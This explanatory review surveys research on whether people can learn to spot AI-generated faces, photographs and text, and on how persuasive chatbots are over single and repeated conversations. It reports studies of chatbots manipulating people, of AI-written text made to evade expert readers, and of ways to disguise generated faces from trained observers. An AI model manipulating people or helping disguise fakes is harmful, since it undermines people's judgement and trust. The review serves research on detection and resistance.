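How well untrained people detect AI-generated pictures varies a great deal with the pictures. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers covering many generators, including early ones, and found an average accuracy of about 53 per cent for images and 57 per cent for video, where guessing would give 50. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz that mixed pictures from GANs and newer diffusion models. The players got 62 per cent right.

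Most of the image tools that the public uses run on diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. The pictures in the analysts' test came from a larger pool that mixed real photographs with images from three of these tools, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. Members of the public correctly identified 72 per cent of the real photographs in that pool and 76 per cent of the AI images. Many of the pictures showed groups or whole bodies, which give people more places to find a mistake than a close-up face does.

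StyleGAN portraits are harder to detect. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested how well ordinary people and 36 super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, could spot StyleGAN2 faces. The researchers first removed generated faces with obvious flaws. The ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance. The super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15 per cent and a more motivated group by 7 per cent, but did much worse than they usually do with real faces.

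Developers have since replaced most of the generators in these studies, so people's accuracy on the latest pictures is probably lower. Participants were also told to expect fakes, while someone scrolling through social media has no particular reason to expect them.

### Five minutes of training on flaws

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), 290 of 664 participants took a five-minute lesson. They saw six AI-generated faces with a flaw pointed out in each, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd line where the hair met the face. They then judged ten practice faces, were told after each whether they were right, and saw the six examples again.

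In one experiment, people judged 80 real and 80 AI-made faces one at a time. The table gives results for super-recognisers and for ordinary people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The rates for real faces are rough conversions from the published averages for discernment and response bias.

| Group | AI faces called fake | Real faces called fake | Discernment (d′) |
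|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, no lesson | 31% | About 46% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary people, lesson | 51% | About 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | Just under 40% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | Just under 40% | 0.74 |

Ordinary people without the lesson did worse than guessing because the AI faces looked more real to them than the photographs did, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism. The lesson raised performance only to chance, and people who took it called about half the AI faces and half the real ones fake. Super-recognisers caught many more fakes without rejecting more real faces.

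In the other experiment, participants saw a real face and an AI face side by side and chose which was fake. Ordinary people were right 42 per cent of the time without the lesson and 48 per cent with it. The untrained group would have scored 58 per cent by reversing every answer, so they were picking up a difference between the faces but tended to mistake the AI face for the real one. The lesson about teeth and hairlines did not raise scores above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

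Gray and colleagues recruited new volunteers for the trained groups instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Trained participants also spent longer on each face. According to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, Meike Ramon, who reviewed the paper before publication, pointed out that nobody had retested the participants later.

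Both the lesson and the test used StyleGAN3, so the results don't show whether the lesson would help with a newer generator, let alone with faces chosen to have no visible flaws. Earlier research on passport photographs gives some idea. Criminals can blend two people's photographs into one so that both people can use the same passport. In studies that Gray and colleagues describe, training helped people spot these blends when the researchers left blurred hair and jawlines in the images. In another study, the researchers removed such flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin, but the training had no detectable effect.

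### Half an hour with an expert

In the study by Kamali and colleagues, 32 of the intelligence analysts received a longer lesson, in which an expert spent 30 minutes showing them 50 AI images and seven real photographs. The AI images showed errors in bodies and textures, objects that couldn't work, impossible lighting, and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The real photographs had ordinary faults, such as poor focus or compression, to show that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake. Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 after it, giving 2,544 usable answers.

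The researchers report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent. They attribute most of the gain to real photographs, where they report a rise of 14 points. If so, the lesson avoided lowering accuracy on real images, a common side effect of such training. In an earlier study that they cite, training on GAN faces raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

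However, the 9-point figure doesn't measure the effect of the lesson. Kamali and colleagues divided the pictures into sets A and B. Some analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, and their accuracy rose by 1 point. The others judged set B first, and their accuracy rose by 10 points. The 9 points are the difference between these two gains. Both groups took the lesson, so subtracting one gain from the other cancels its effect, and the remaining difference mostly reflects set A being easier.

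A fairer estimate comes from comparing how people who had and had not taken the lesson answered for the same pictures. These percentages come from the study's published regression, so rounding may have put them off by a point or two.

| Pictures | Right before the lesson | Right after the lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, real | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| Set B, real | 61% | 63% | +2 |
| Set A, AI-made | 78% | 87% | +9 |
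| Set B, AI-made | 77% | 84% | +7 |

The average gain is about 5 or 6 points, and most of it comes from catching more fakes. This is consistent with the study's signal detection analysis, in which discernment rose by a statistically significant 0.36 and the analysts leaned slightly more towards answering "AI-generated". The lesson seems to have helped without making analysts reject more real photographs, but it did not make them much better at recognising real ones, as the researchers claim it did. The researchers' most striking result, a 40-point gain on portraits, comes from the same subtraction and needs the same caution.

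No group judged both sets without the lesson, so some of the gain could come from practice. The test pictures came from the same 2024 pool of generators as the lesson. Five of the test pictures had also appeared in the lesson, but leaving them out did not weaken the result. The analysts spent an average of 27 seconds on each picture, and nobody retested them later.

### Learning to use overall impressions

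In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught 45 people to use their general impressions of a face instead of looking for flaws. The training took about 30 minutes, according to Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*. Participants saw faces labelled as human or AI and rated each for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Nobody told them how these qualities differed between the two kinds of face, so they had to learn it from the labels.

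Every participant improved when tested on new faces, and average accuracy nearly doubled, from 41.4 to 81.1 per cent according to the Russian news site Rambler. If those figures are right, participants did more than learn to reverse their first impressions, which would have raised their accuracy only to about 59 per cent. A separate group took the test twice without training, and their results ruled out practice as the explanation. MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports a gain of nearly 30 per cent in an online replication in Canada.

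This gain is much larger than either lesson on flaws produced. But the faces again came from StyleGAN, and Dawel says in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that her team still has to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators. The team is also working on making the benefit last.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits of training people to detect StyleGAN faces can last for weeks. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, 2024) combined advice on useful features with practice on examples. Across four experiments with 661 people, performance on StyleGAN2 faces rose from below chance to above it, and it was still above chance 20 days later in the experiments that retested people. However, the training is of limited use if the next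 generator removes the differences people have learned to see.

### Will impressions outlast flaws?

Dawel and colleagues argue that overall impressions may be a more durable defence because they reflect how generators learn. Common features appear far more often than rare ones in the training data, so a generator tends to produce faces near the average. Dunn and colleagues checked this with neural networks built to identify faces, and the networks placed AI faces closer than real faces to the centre of the range of human faces. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI-made the nearer it was to the centre, but ordinary participants did not show this pattern.

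Correcting this bias would be harder than adding photographs of closed eyes, because no single feature is wrong and the bias may return whenever a developer trains a new model on a similar collection. Developers also have little commercial reason to make faces plainer if customers prefer attractive portraits.

But in StyleGAN, part of the averageness is under the user's control. The program represents a face as a list of numbers, w, and a setting called truncation, ψ, moves every face towards the average, w̄:

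w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ at 1, faces keep all their variety. The study of children's faces used 0.75, which removes a quarter of each face's distance from the average. Users lower ψ because unusual faces tend to have more flaws. Someone who wanted to fool people trained by Dawel's method could raise ψ to get more distinctive faces, then discard those with badly rendered teeth or earrings. Without that selection, raising ψ would make faces less average but would also tend to add visible flaws.

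Measurements of how people perceive AI faces can also help make those faces harder to detect. The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* describes an algorithm that used people's ratings of 14 attributes to tell AI faces from human ones accurately. Someone with a similar algorithm could generate thousands of faces and keep those it classified as human. A developer could go further and train the generator against the algorithm, since a GAN already trains its generator to produce images that another program classifies as real. Users of text-prompted tools could ask for a lopsided, memorable or expressive face. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that changing the prompt can be enough to remove an older visual clue.

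Impressions will therefore probably remain useful for longer than individual flaws in spotting AI pictures that nobody has tried to disguise. There is little reason to expect the same for pictures from a determined deceiver. Researchers could test this directly by training people on ordinary AI faces and then showing them faces that an algorithm had chosen for looking distinctive and asymmetrical. None of the three training studies did this, or tested people on faces from a newer generator than the one used in training.

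Judging by impressions could also be unfair to real people with symmetrical or conventional faces. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which participants saw only genuine photographs. Most confidently called many of the faces fake, and their impressions strongly influenced these judgements. These participants had no training, so the study doesn't show that Dawel's method would cause the same mistakes. But a retouched portrait of a real person may have the smoothness and balance that the training teaches people to distrust.

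### From the picture to its source

If people can no longer recognize AI-generated pictures by looking at them, they have to ask where pictures came from. Software is only of limited help in checking the pictures themselves. Kamali and colleagues cite tests in which the leading free detection programs scored between 0.41 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Detectors do worse after someone crops, resizes or compresses a picture, as social media sites routinely do.

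Checking the source can mean looking for the earliest copy, finding other photographs of the same event or asking a witness. This still works when the visual cues disappear, because a bridge that collapses only in a fake picture is still standing. But it takes longer than looking at a picture, and people don't always do it well. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which searching online to check misinformation made people more likely to believe it. General advice from Facebook on spotting false news, which included checking sources, improved Americans' discernment by 26.5 per cent, but the effect did not last.

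In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had sent people to inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late. Better training in spotting fakes might have made no difference, because even staff who were 90 per cent sure that the picture was fake would have had good reason to stop the trains.

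Records of a picture's origin, or provenance, could make some checks faster. Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how the picture was made and edited. The signature can show that nobody has altered the record, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and many genuine photographs never had one. If 5 per cent of honest photographs carried such records, someone who believed only signed pictures would reject the other 95 per cent. A valid record also doesn't prove that the scene was real, since someone can photograph a screen.

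Services can verify users instead of checking their pictures. Scientific American reports that Zoom and Tinder let users submit biometric identification, such as retinal scans, to help prove that a real person is behind a profile. Users then have to trust a company with information they can't change if someone steals it, and verification doesn't stop a real person from lying.

The burden falls most heavily on honest people who can't easily prove where a picture came from. A newspaper can pay for cameras that digitally sign their photographs and for staff who call witnesses. A passer-by who photographs a damaged bridge on an old phone may have neither a signed record nor a known name, and a protester may have good reason to hide both.

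## AI-written text

A reader trying to tell whether a person or a program wrote something has only the wording, tone and content to go on. Most people have ideas about how machines write. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested those ideas with short self-descriptions of the kind people post on Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelance workers. Half of the profiles came from such sites, and the rest came from language models (programs that generate text) that the researchers had trained further on real profiles.

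In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy did not help, and neither did telling others after each answer whether they had been right.

People agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance, so their answers weren't random. They tended to think a person had written a profile if it used "I", mentioned family or contained contractions, but first-person words and family topics were about as common in the AI profiles. They took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, although these were more common in human profiles. They also noticed nonsense and repetition, which really were more common in AI text. A rule that used only those two signs would have been right 58.8 per cent of the time, so the wrong cues cancelled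 out the benefit of the correct ones.

### Selecting text that seems human

Jakesch and colleagues then used these mistakes to fool new readers. They generated a large number of profiles with the same language models and scored them with programs they had already trained on the answers from the main experiments to predict whether people would think a profile was human. They kept the top-scoring fifth and randomly drew 100 of those profiles for each type of site.

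The new participants judged the selected profiles to be human 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for profiles that people had written and 51.6 per cent for unselected AI profiles. For the freelancers' profiles, where the researchers combined two methods of prediction, the figure was 71 per cent.

This is a small example of an optimizer exploiting a human rule of thumb. The language models did not get any better at writing, and the prediction programs matched people's individual judgments only about 58 per cent of the time. That was enough because spare profiles took almost no effort to produce, so the researchers could throw away four out of five. A stricter selection might have fooled more people, but they did not try one.

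### Readers who write with chatbots

Some people are much better than others at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles and judge whether a human or an AI wrote each one. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57 per cent of the AI articles but also flagged about 52 per cent of the human ones. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average.

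Five other readers, who often used language models to write or edit, judged whether people or AI had written each of 300 articles. They read the articles in five rounds, each with 30 by people and 30 by AI. They had no training and did not learn which of their answers were wrong. The majority vote of the five was wrong about only one article.

| AI articles in the round | Caught by majority vote, out of 30 | Caught by the weakest reader, out of 30 | Most human articles flagged by any one reader, out of 30 |
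|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 26 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 30 | 26 | 3 |
| o1-pro | 29 | 5 | 3 |
| o1-pro, "humanized" | 30 | 0 | 7 |

In the last and hardest round, the researchers paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and prompted OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it. The readers' majority vote still identified every article as AI-written, although they felt less sure. But one of the five, who had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, marked every humanized AI article as human. Jakesch and colleagues had found the same mistake in untrained readers.

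The readers mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", in 53 per cent of their explanations, more often than any other clue. They also noticed lists of three items, vague and optimistic endings, and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. One reader watched for names, and 70 per cent of the Claude articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Another noticed fewer oddities in Claude's articles because Claude's characteristic words differed from ChatGPT's. The group did better than most of its members partly because they looked for different things.

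Practice probably worked because these readers had seen a great deal of AI text on many subjects and knew where it came from. People who ask a chatbot for a draft know that a machine wrote it, and those who edit such drafts every day keep removing the same phrases. Participants in the freelancers' experiment got feedback on only 12 short profiles. Feedback can work in better conditions. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told after each text whether they had been right became more accurate, and better at judging their own ability, than people who had to wait until the end.

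The two main studies differ in more than their readers' experience. Jakesch and colleagues used profiles of fewer than 100 words, written by models trained to imitate such profiles, whereas the other study used longer articles from chatbots with a recognisable style. People who write and edit for a living may also have been closer readers before they ever used a chatbot. The researchers noticed the first of the five readers because that person scored well, but the other four joined because they had similar experience, and most of the articles were new to all five.

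Newer models have replaced the three in the study, so its results don't show how well the same readers would do now. Russell and colleagues also didn't repeat the procedure that had worked against untrained readers, which would have meant generating many articles, predicting the experts' votes and keeping the most convincing. They asked a model to avoid a list of clues, which is a much weaker attack than searching for articles that fool the experts.

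### The rise and fall of "delve"

In scientific papers, "delve" and its other forms appeared about once per million words in 2020 and about 28 times per million in 2024, according to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Early versions of ChatGPT used the word unusually often, so it became a clue that a text was AI-written. In March and April 2024, researchers made such clues public by publishing lists of the words that chatbots overused.

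*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) examined the abstracts of almost 1.3 million papers posted on arXiv, an online archive, between 2018 and 2024. Use of "delve", "intricate", "realm" and other well-known chatbot words began to decline in April 2024. Chatbots also favoured "significant", an ordinary word that seldom arouses suspicion, but its use kept rising.

Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using chatbots but had started to avoid the embarrassing words. The decline began before the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a new model behind ChatGPT that other researchers had credited for it. Authors could also cut down on these words easily. When Geng and Trotta told a chatbot not to use four of them, it used them less, though it did not stop entirely.

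The timing is good evidence that authors reacted, but there could be other causes, such as some authors switching to a different chatbot that spring. Models did change later. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* reports that GPT-4o-mini used "delve" less than GPT-3.5 had, and "underscore" much more. One explanation it considers is that the human raters who help train the models had grown tired of some words. *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compared five models and found that the words they favoured depended more on the model's year than on the company that made it.

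"Underscore" helps to separate the two explanations. It was on the published lists too, so authors who were removing suspicious words should have removed it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) counts words in 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction:

| Uses per 10,000 words | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

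Authors avoiding listed words would not alone explain why one of those words vanished while another kept spreading, but a change in the models would. Authors probably started the decline of the most notorious words, and new models probably completed it. If the decline was steady, use of "delve" at this conference halved about every seven months after 2024.

*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 words suspected of being signs of AI use in the abstracts of engineering articles. Their combined rate peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December, still about twice the 2022 rate. Use of "showcase" fell by 34 per cent from the first half of 2025 to the second, while use of "paradigm" rose by 78 per cent. Cokyasar cannot tell whether the tools or the authors changed. Either way, a reader who learned in 2024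 which words to look for would now be looking for some of the wrong ones.

Changes that nobody looks for may last longer. In the conference papers, a program could distinguish papers from before and after 2024 using only words such as "of", "across" and "while". Given one paper from each period, it would identify the later one about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when the dividing year was 2014. Authors had become more likely to write "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface". Few people would notice this in a single paper, so authors have little reason to correct it. But some of the changes began before these authors could have used chatbots, so AI may not be responsible for all of them.

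### The em dash

The em dash, a long dash that often replaces a comma or brackets, became a popular sign of AI text partly because ordinary keyboards have no key for it, as *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) explains. Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* reports that GPT-3.5 did not use em dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor.

Yet Russell and colleagues compiled a guide from their expert readers' clues that describes AI text as avoiding dashes, even though GPT-4o wrote many of the AI articles. The human articles came from newspapers and magazines, whose writers may use even more dashes than a chatbot. A dash can therefore suggest AI in a student's essay but a human writer in a magazine.

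OpenAI has since made ChatGPT better at following instructions not to use em dashes, but Gizmodo reports that each user has to give this instruction in the settings. The change therefore removes em dashes mainly from the text of people who know that the dashes look suspicious.

### Wrongly accused writers

Readers now accuse some people who used em dashes long before chatbots did of not doing their own writing. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found an em dash in the discussion section of 4.2 per cent of medical papers posted online before ChatGPT's release and 11.6 per cent of those posted afterwards. If writers' own habits had not changed, more than a third of the later papers with a dash would have had one anyway, so such accusations could often be wrong.

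Even good readers would wrongly accuse many people of using AI if most writing were human. The five experts in the study by Russell and colleagues individually caught between 59 and 97 per cent of the AI articles, averaging 87 per cent. They wrongly flagged between 1.3 and 12 per cent of the human ones, averaging 5.6 per cent. If a teacher with these average rates read 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, the teacher would catch 87 and wrongly accuse about 50 students, so more than one accusation in three would be false. A teacher who did as badly as the inexperienced readers would catch 57 and wrongly accuse about 470.

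By majority vote, the experts labelled none of the 150 human articles as AI-written, although that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2 per cent. The process cost about $10 per article, which a school could afford for a disputed essay but not for every piece of homework. When individual experts mistook human writing for AI text, they often pointed to words such as "delve" and "crucial".

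Many teachers use software instead. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers regularly used AI detectors, although many leading universities now warn their staff against them. The paper is about the risk to autistic writers. Cokyasar cites research showing that detectors also misjudge people who write well in English as an additional language. These writers can't easily prove their innocence, and a student who changes an honest essay to avoid suspicion may make it worse.

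Jakesch and colleagues suggest giving AI systems a recognisable "accent" so that readers could trust their instincts again, but many users would want to remove it. Volunteer editors at Wikipedia compiled a public list of the signs of AI writing, and Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes Humanizer, a program that uses the list to tell a chatbot what to avoid. Publishers can ask authors to declare their use of AI, but few authors do so unprompted. In Cokyasar's sample, 3.7 per cent of engineering articles from 2025 contained such a statement, and about four in five of these came from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration.

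It is harder to measure how far people have changed their own writing to avoid suspicion. When "delve" disappears from an abstract, the author may have cut it from a chatbot's draft or given up a word they had always used. People are also picking up chatbots' vocabulary. Scientific American describes a study that found a surge in words typical of ChatGPT in videos and podcasts in the 18 months after its release, including in unscripted conversation. Someone who writes "delve" may therefore have picked it up from a chatbot, or from a friend who uses one, but written every sentence themselves.

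## Persuasive chatbots

Someone who recognises AI-written text may still find it convincing. A chatbot can also answer each objection as a person raises it, which an article or advertisement can't. If people learn to resist AI persuasion as they learned to ignore banner ads, later conversations should change their minds less than earlier ones. Researchers have measured the effect of a single conversation in detail but have studied the effect of repeated conversations far less.

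### How persuasive chatbots have become

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The results varied widely between studies, and some of the models were as old as GPT-3.

Newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared six leading models with human persuaders. Several of the researchers work for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the study. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again.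 A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included randomly recruited members of the public and the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

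| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54 per cent more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

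The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. In the first two experiments, the groups that made more claims changed people's minds more.

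The fourth experiment used real money. People talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### A fading opinion is different from growing resistance

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they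 gave.

If the AI's effect on opinion faded at a steady rate, its half-life was between three and four months. That is the half-life of a persuaded opinion, which differs from the half-life of an exploit. Suppose a chatbot raises a woman's support for a policy from 50 to 63 in January, and by November it has drifted back to 52. If a chatbot then raises her support for a different policy by 13 points, she is no more resistant, but if the rise is only 6 points, she may have become harder to persuade. A November survey can't distinguish these cases unless someone tries to persuade her again.

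Fading does little to protect someone who has these conversations often. At the same half-life, more than 80 per cent of the change would remain after a month, so monthly conversations could keep pushing an opinion further unless later conversations had less effect. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

Their own data could provide a first test of resistance. In the three policy experiments, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, about four each. The main statistical model adjusts for how many conversations a person had already had, but treats the AI's effect as constant from the first to the last. Letting that effect vary would show whether it shrank. The answer would be tentative, since people who kept coming back may have been unusually open to such conversations, and some of their partners were human.

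### Would people dismiss arguments from a machine?

Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether AI persuasion will limit itself because people come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-made. They call the evidence for this weak, citing research by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, also conclude from earlier research that such labels do not reliably reduce the influence of AI messages.

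These findings suggest that people do not currently discount an argument much because a machine wrote it, though this could change. A label identifies the source but gives no reason to distrust it, and may even reassure people who have had good experiences with chatbots. It might have more effect on people whom chatbots had repeatedly misled. But if every harmless message carries a label, people could also learn to ignore labels as they do routine security warnings.

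To adapt, people would first have to notice that a chatbot had misled them, and participants in the policy experiments were bad at this. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Making many claims can therefore work as an exploit, since it seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true. This exploit is hard to learn to recognise, because a well-informed and honest person may also offer many facts.

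Knowing the subject may not do much to help people resist a chatbot's persuasion either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who said they had more experience of a subject, such as physics or logic, answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard were more resistant, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring this trait. These are correlations, so they don't show that encouraging people to think harder would protect them.

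People notice some kinds of bad argument. In research by Landes and colleagues, participants were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Readers can detect a weak justification from the message alone, but they usually can't detect a false statistic that way.

### What happens over repeated conversations

The best evidence on repeated exposure concerns advice rather than deliberate persuasion. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at the AI developer Google DeepMind asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one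 attention check.

After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. Their ratings rose in all three groups. From the first day to the fifth, the increase was about a third of a point with the chatbot that had no personal information and about half a point in the questionnaire group, although that group had started lower. Participants also came to see the chatbots as more competent and useful, and to feel closer to them.

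This is the opposite of what we would expect if exposure alone made people wary. But nobody checked whether participants did what they said they would do. Each day also had its own topic, so later advice may have been easier to follow. No comparison group went without the conversations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of exposure from other changes during the week.

Even if the increase was real, it may have been sensible, since people who get useful advice one day have some reason to trust the same adviser the next. To find out whether people had become easier to mislead, researchers would need to mix bad advice with good and compare responses on the first and last days.

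Akbulut and colleagues included a test of this kind, but only after the fifth session. They asked participants to list uses for a paperclip and had an AI assistant offer suggestions, some physically impossible. People who had used the personalised chatbots accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the others. Because they ran no earlier test, the result doesn't show whether the five days had made anyone more or less careful.

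After the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the questionnaire group. If this happens outside the study, some users may come to rely more on a chatbot's advice while becoming less likely to ask people for a second opinion.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), a small study, claims that repeated manipulation slows people's recovery from it, by 28 per cent after three or more manipulative interactions. The researchers recruited 120 people through academic mailing lists and online professional communities, showed them manipulative and neutral AI responses, and followed them for a week.

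That figure is not reliable. The study's main statistical test implies that all 120 people encountered all four types of manipulation, so it is unclear who could have had fewer than three such interactions. The paper also gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same relationship, and it calculates recovery from the researchers' own mathematical model instead of measuring it.

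Akbulut and colleagues describe two other longitudinal trials. Kirk and colleagues studied whether chatbots that seek a relationship make people more attached to them, and Ibrahim and colleagues studied whether flattering chatbots make human company less satisfying. Neither trial was designed to test whether people become harder to persuade.

Researchers could adapt Google's method for studying search advertisements to test whether people become resistant to persuasive chatbots. Over several weeks, one random group would have conversations with a persuasive chatbot and another would have the same number of neutral conversations. Both groups would then discuss a new issue with the persuasive chatbot. If the chatbot used both sound and misleading arguments, researchers could see whether any resistance came with a better ability to tell them apart.

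### Training people to resist

Fan and colleagues tried to build resistance with LLMimic, an interactive lesson in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose which of two answers would earn a higher reward, seeing their score change as they go. The lesson also includes examples of manipulation and shows how a model can appeal to emotion or use personal details to persuade. It resembles inoculation but focuses on how the persuader works.

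The researchers randomly assigned people to LLMimic or to a video about the history of AI, and the final analysis included 274 of them. Each then encountered one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third recommended hotels and highlighted some as "featured".

LLMimic cut the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42 per cent overall. If half the people who watched the video agreed, about 37 per cent of those who took the lesson would. The estimate is uncertain, and the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent. Everyone faced the chatbot soon after the lesson, so the study didn't measure how long the effect lasts.

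With LLMimic, the success rate was lower for all three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity. People who had learned to tell honest appeals from dishonest ones should have refused the malicious chatbot more often and the charity about as often as before. As far as the results show, LLMimic made people harder to persuade but no better at telling the two kinds of appeal apart.

Fan and colleagues suggest that people did distinguish between the appeals, based on the amounts they gave. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the lesson gave an average of $72 to the charity and $43 to the malicious chatbot, while the video group gave $63 and $61. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and each group had only about 45 people per chatbot to begin with. The sums are also surprisingly large for participants earning $12 an hour, so they may not reflect what people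 would do with their own money.

The lesson didn't seem to work by making people trust AI less. Trust fell by similar amounts in the lesson and video groups, perhaps because the video also discussed AI's limitations. The lesson group even rated the hotel chatbot as more ethical than the video group did, although fewer of them chose the hotel it promoted.

People who rejected every argument from a chatbot would avoid harmful persuasion but also miss persuasion that could help them. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 that AI could also persuade people to adopt them.

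### Manipulative wording and what it achieves

Training to resist manipulation often teaches people to watch for cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) examined how often a model uses such cues and, separately, whether people then change their minds. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro, made by their employer, Google.

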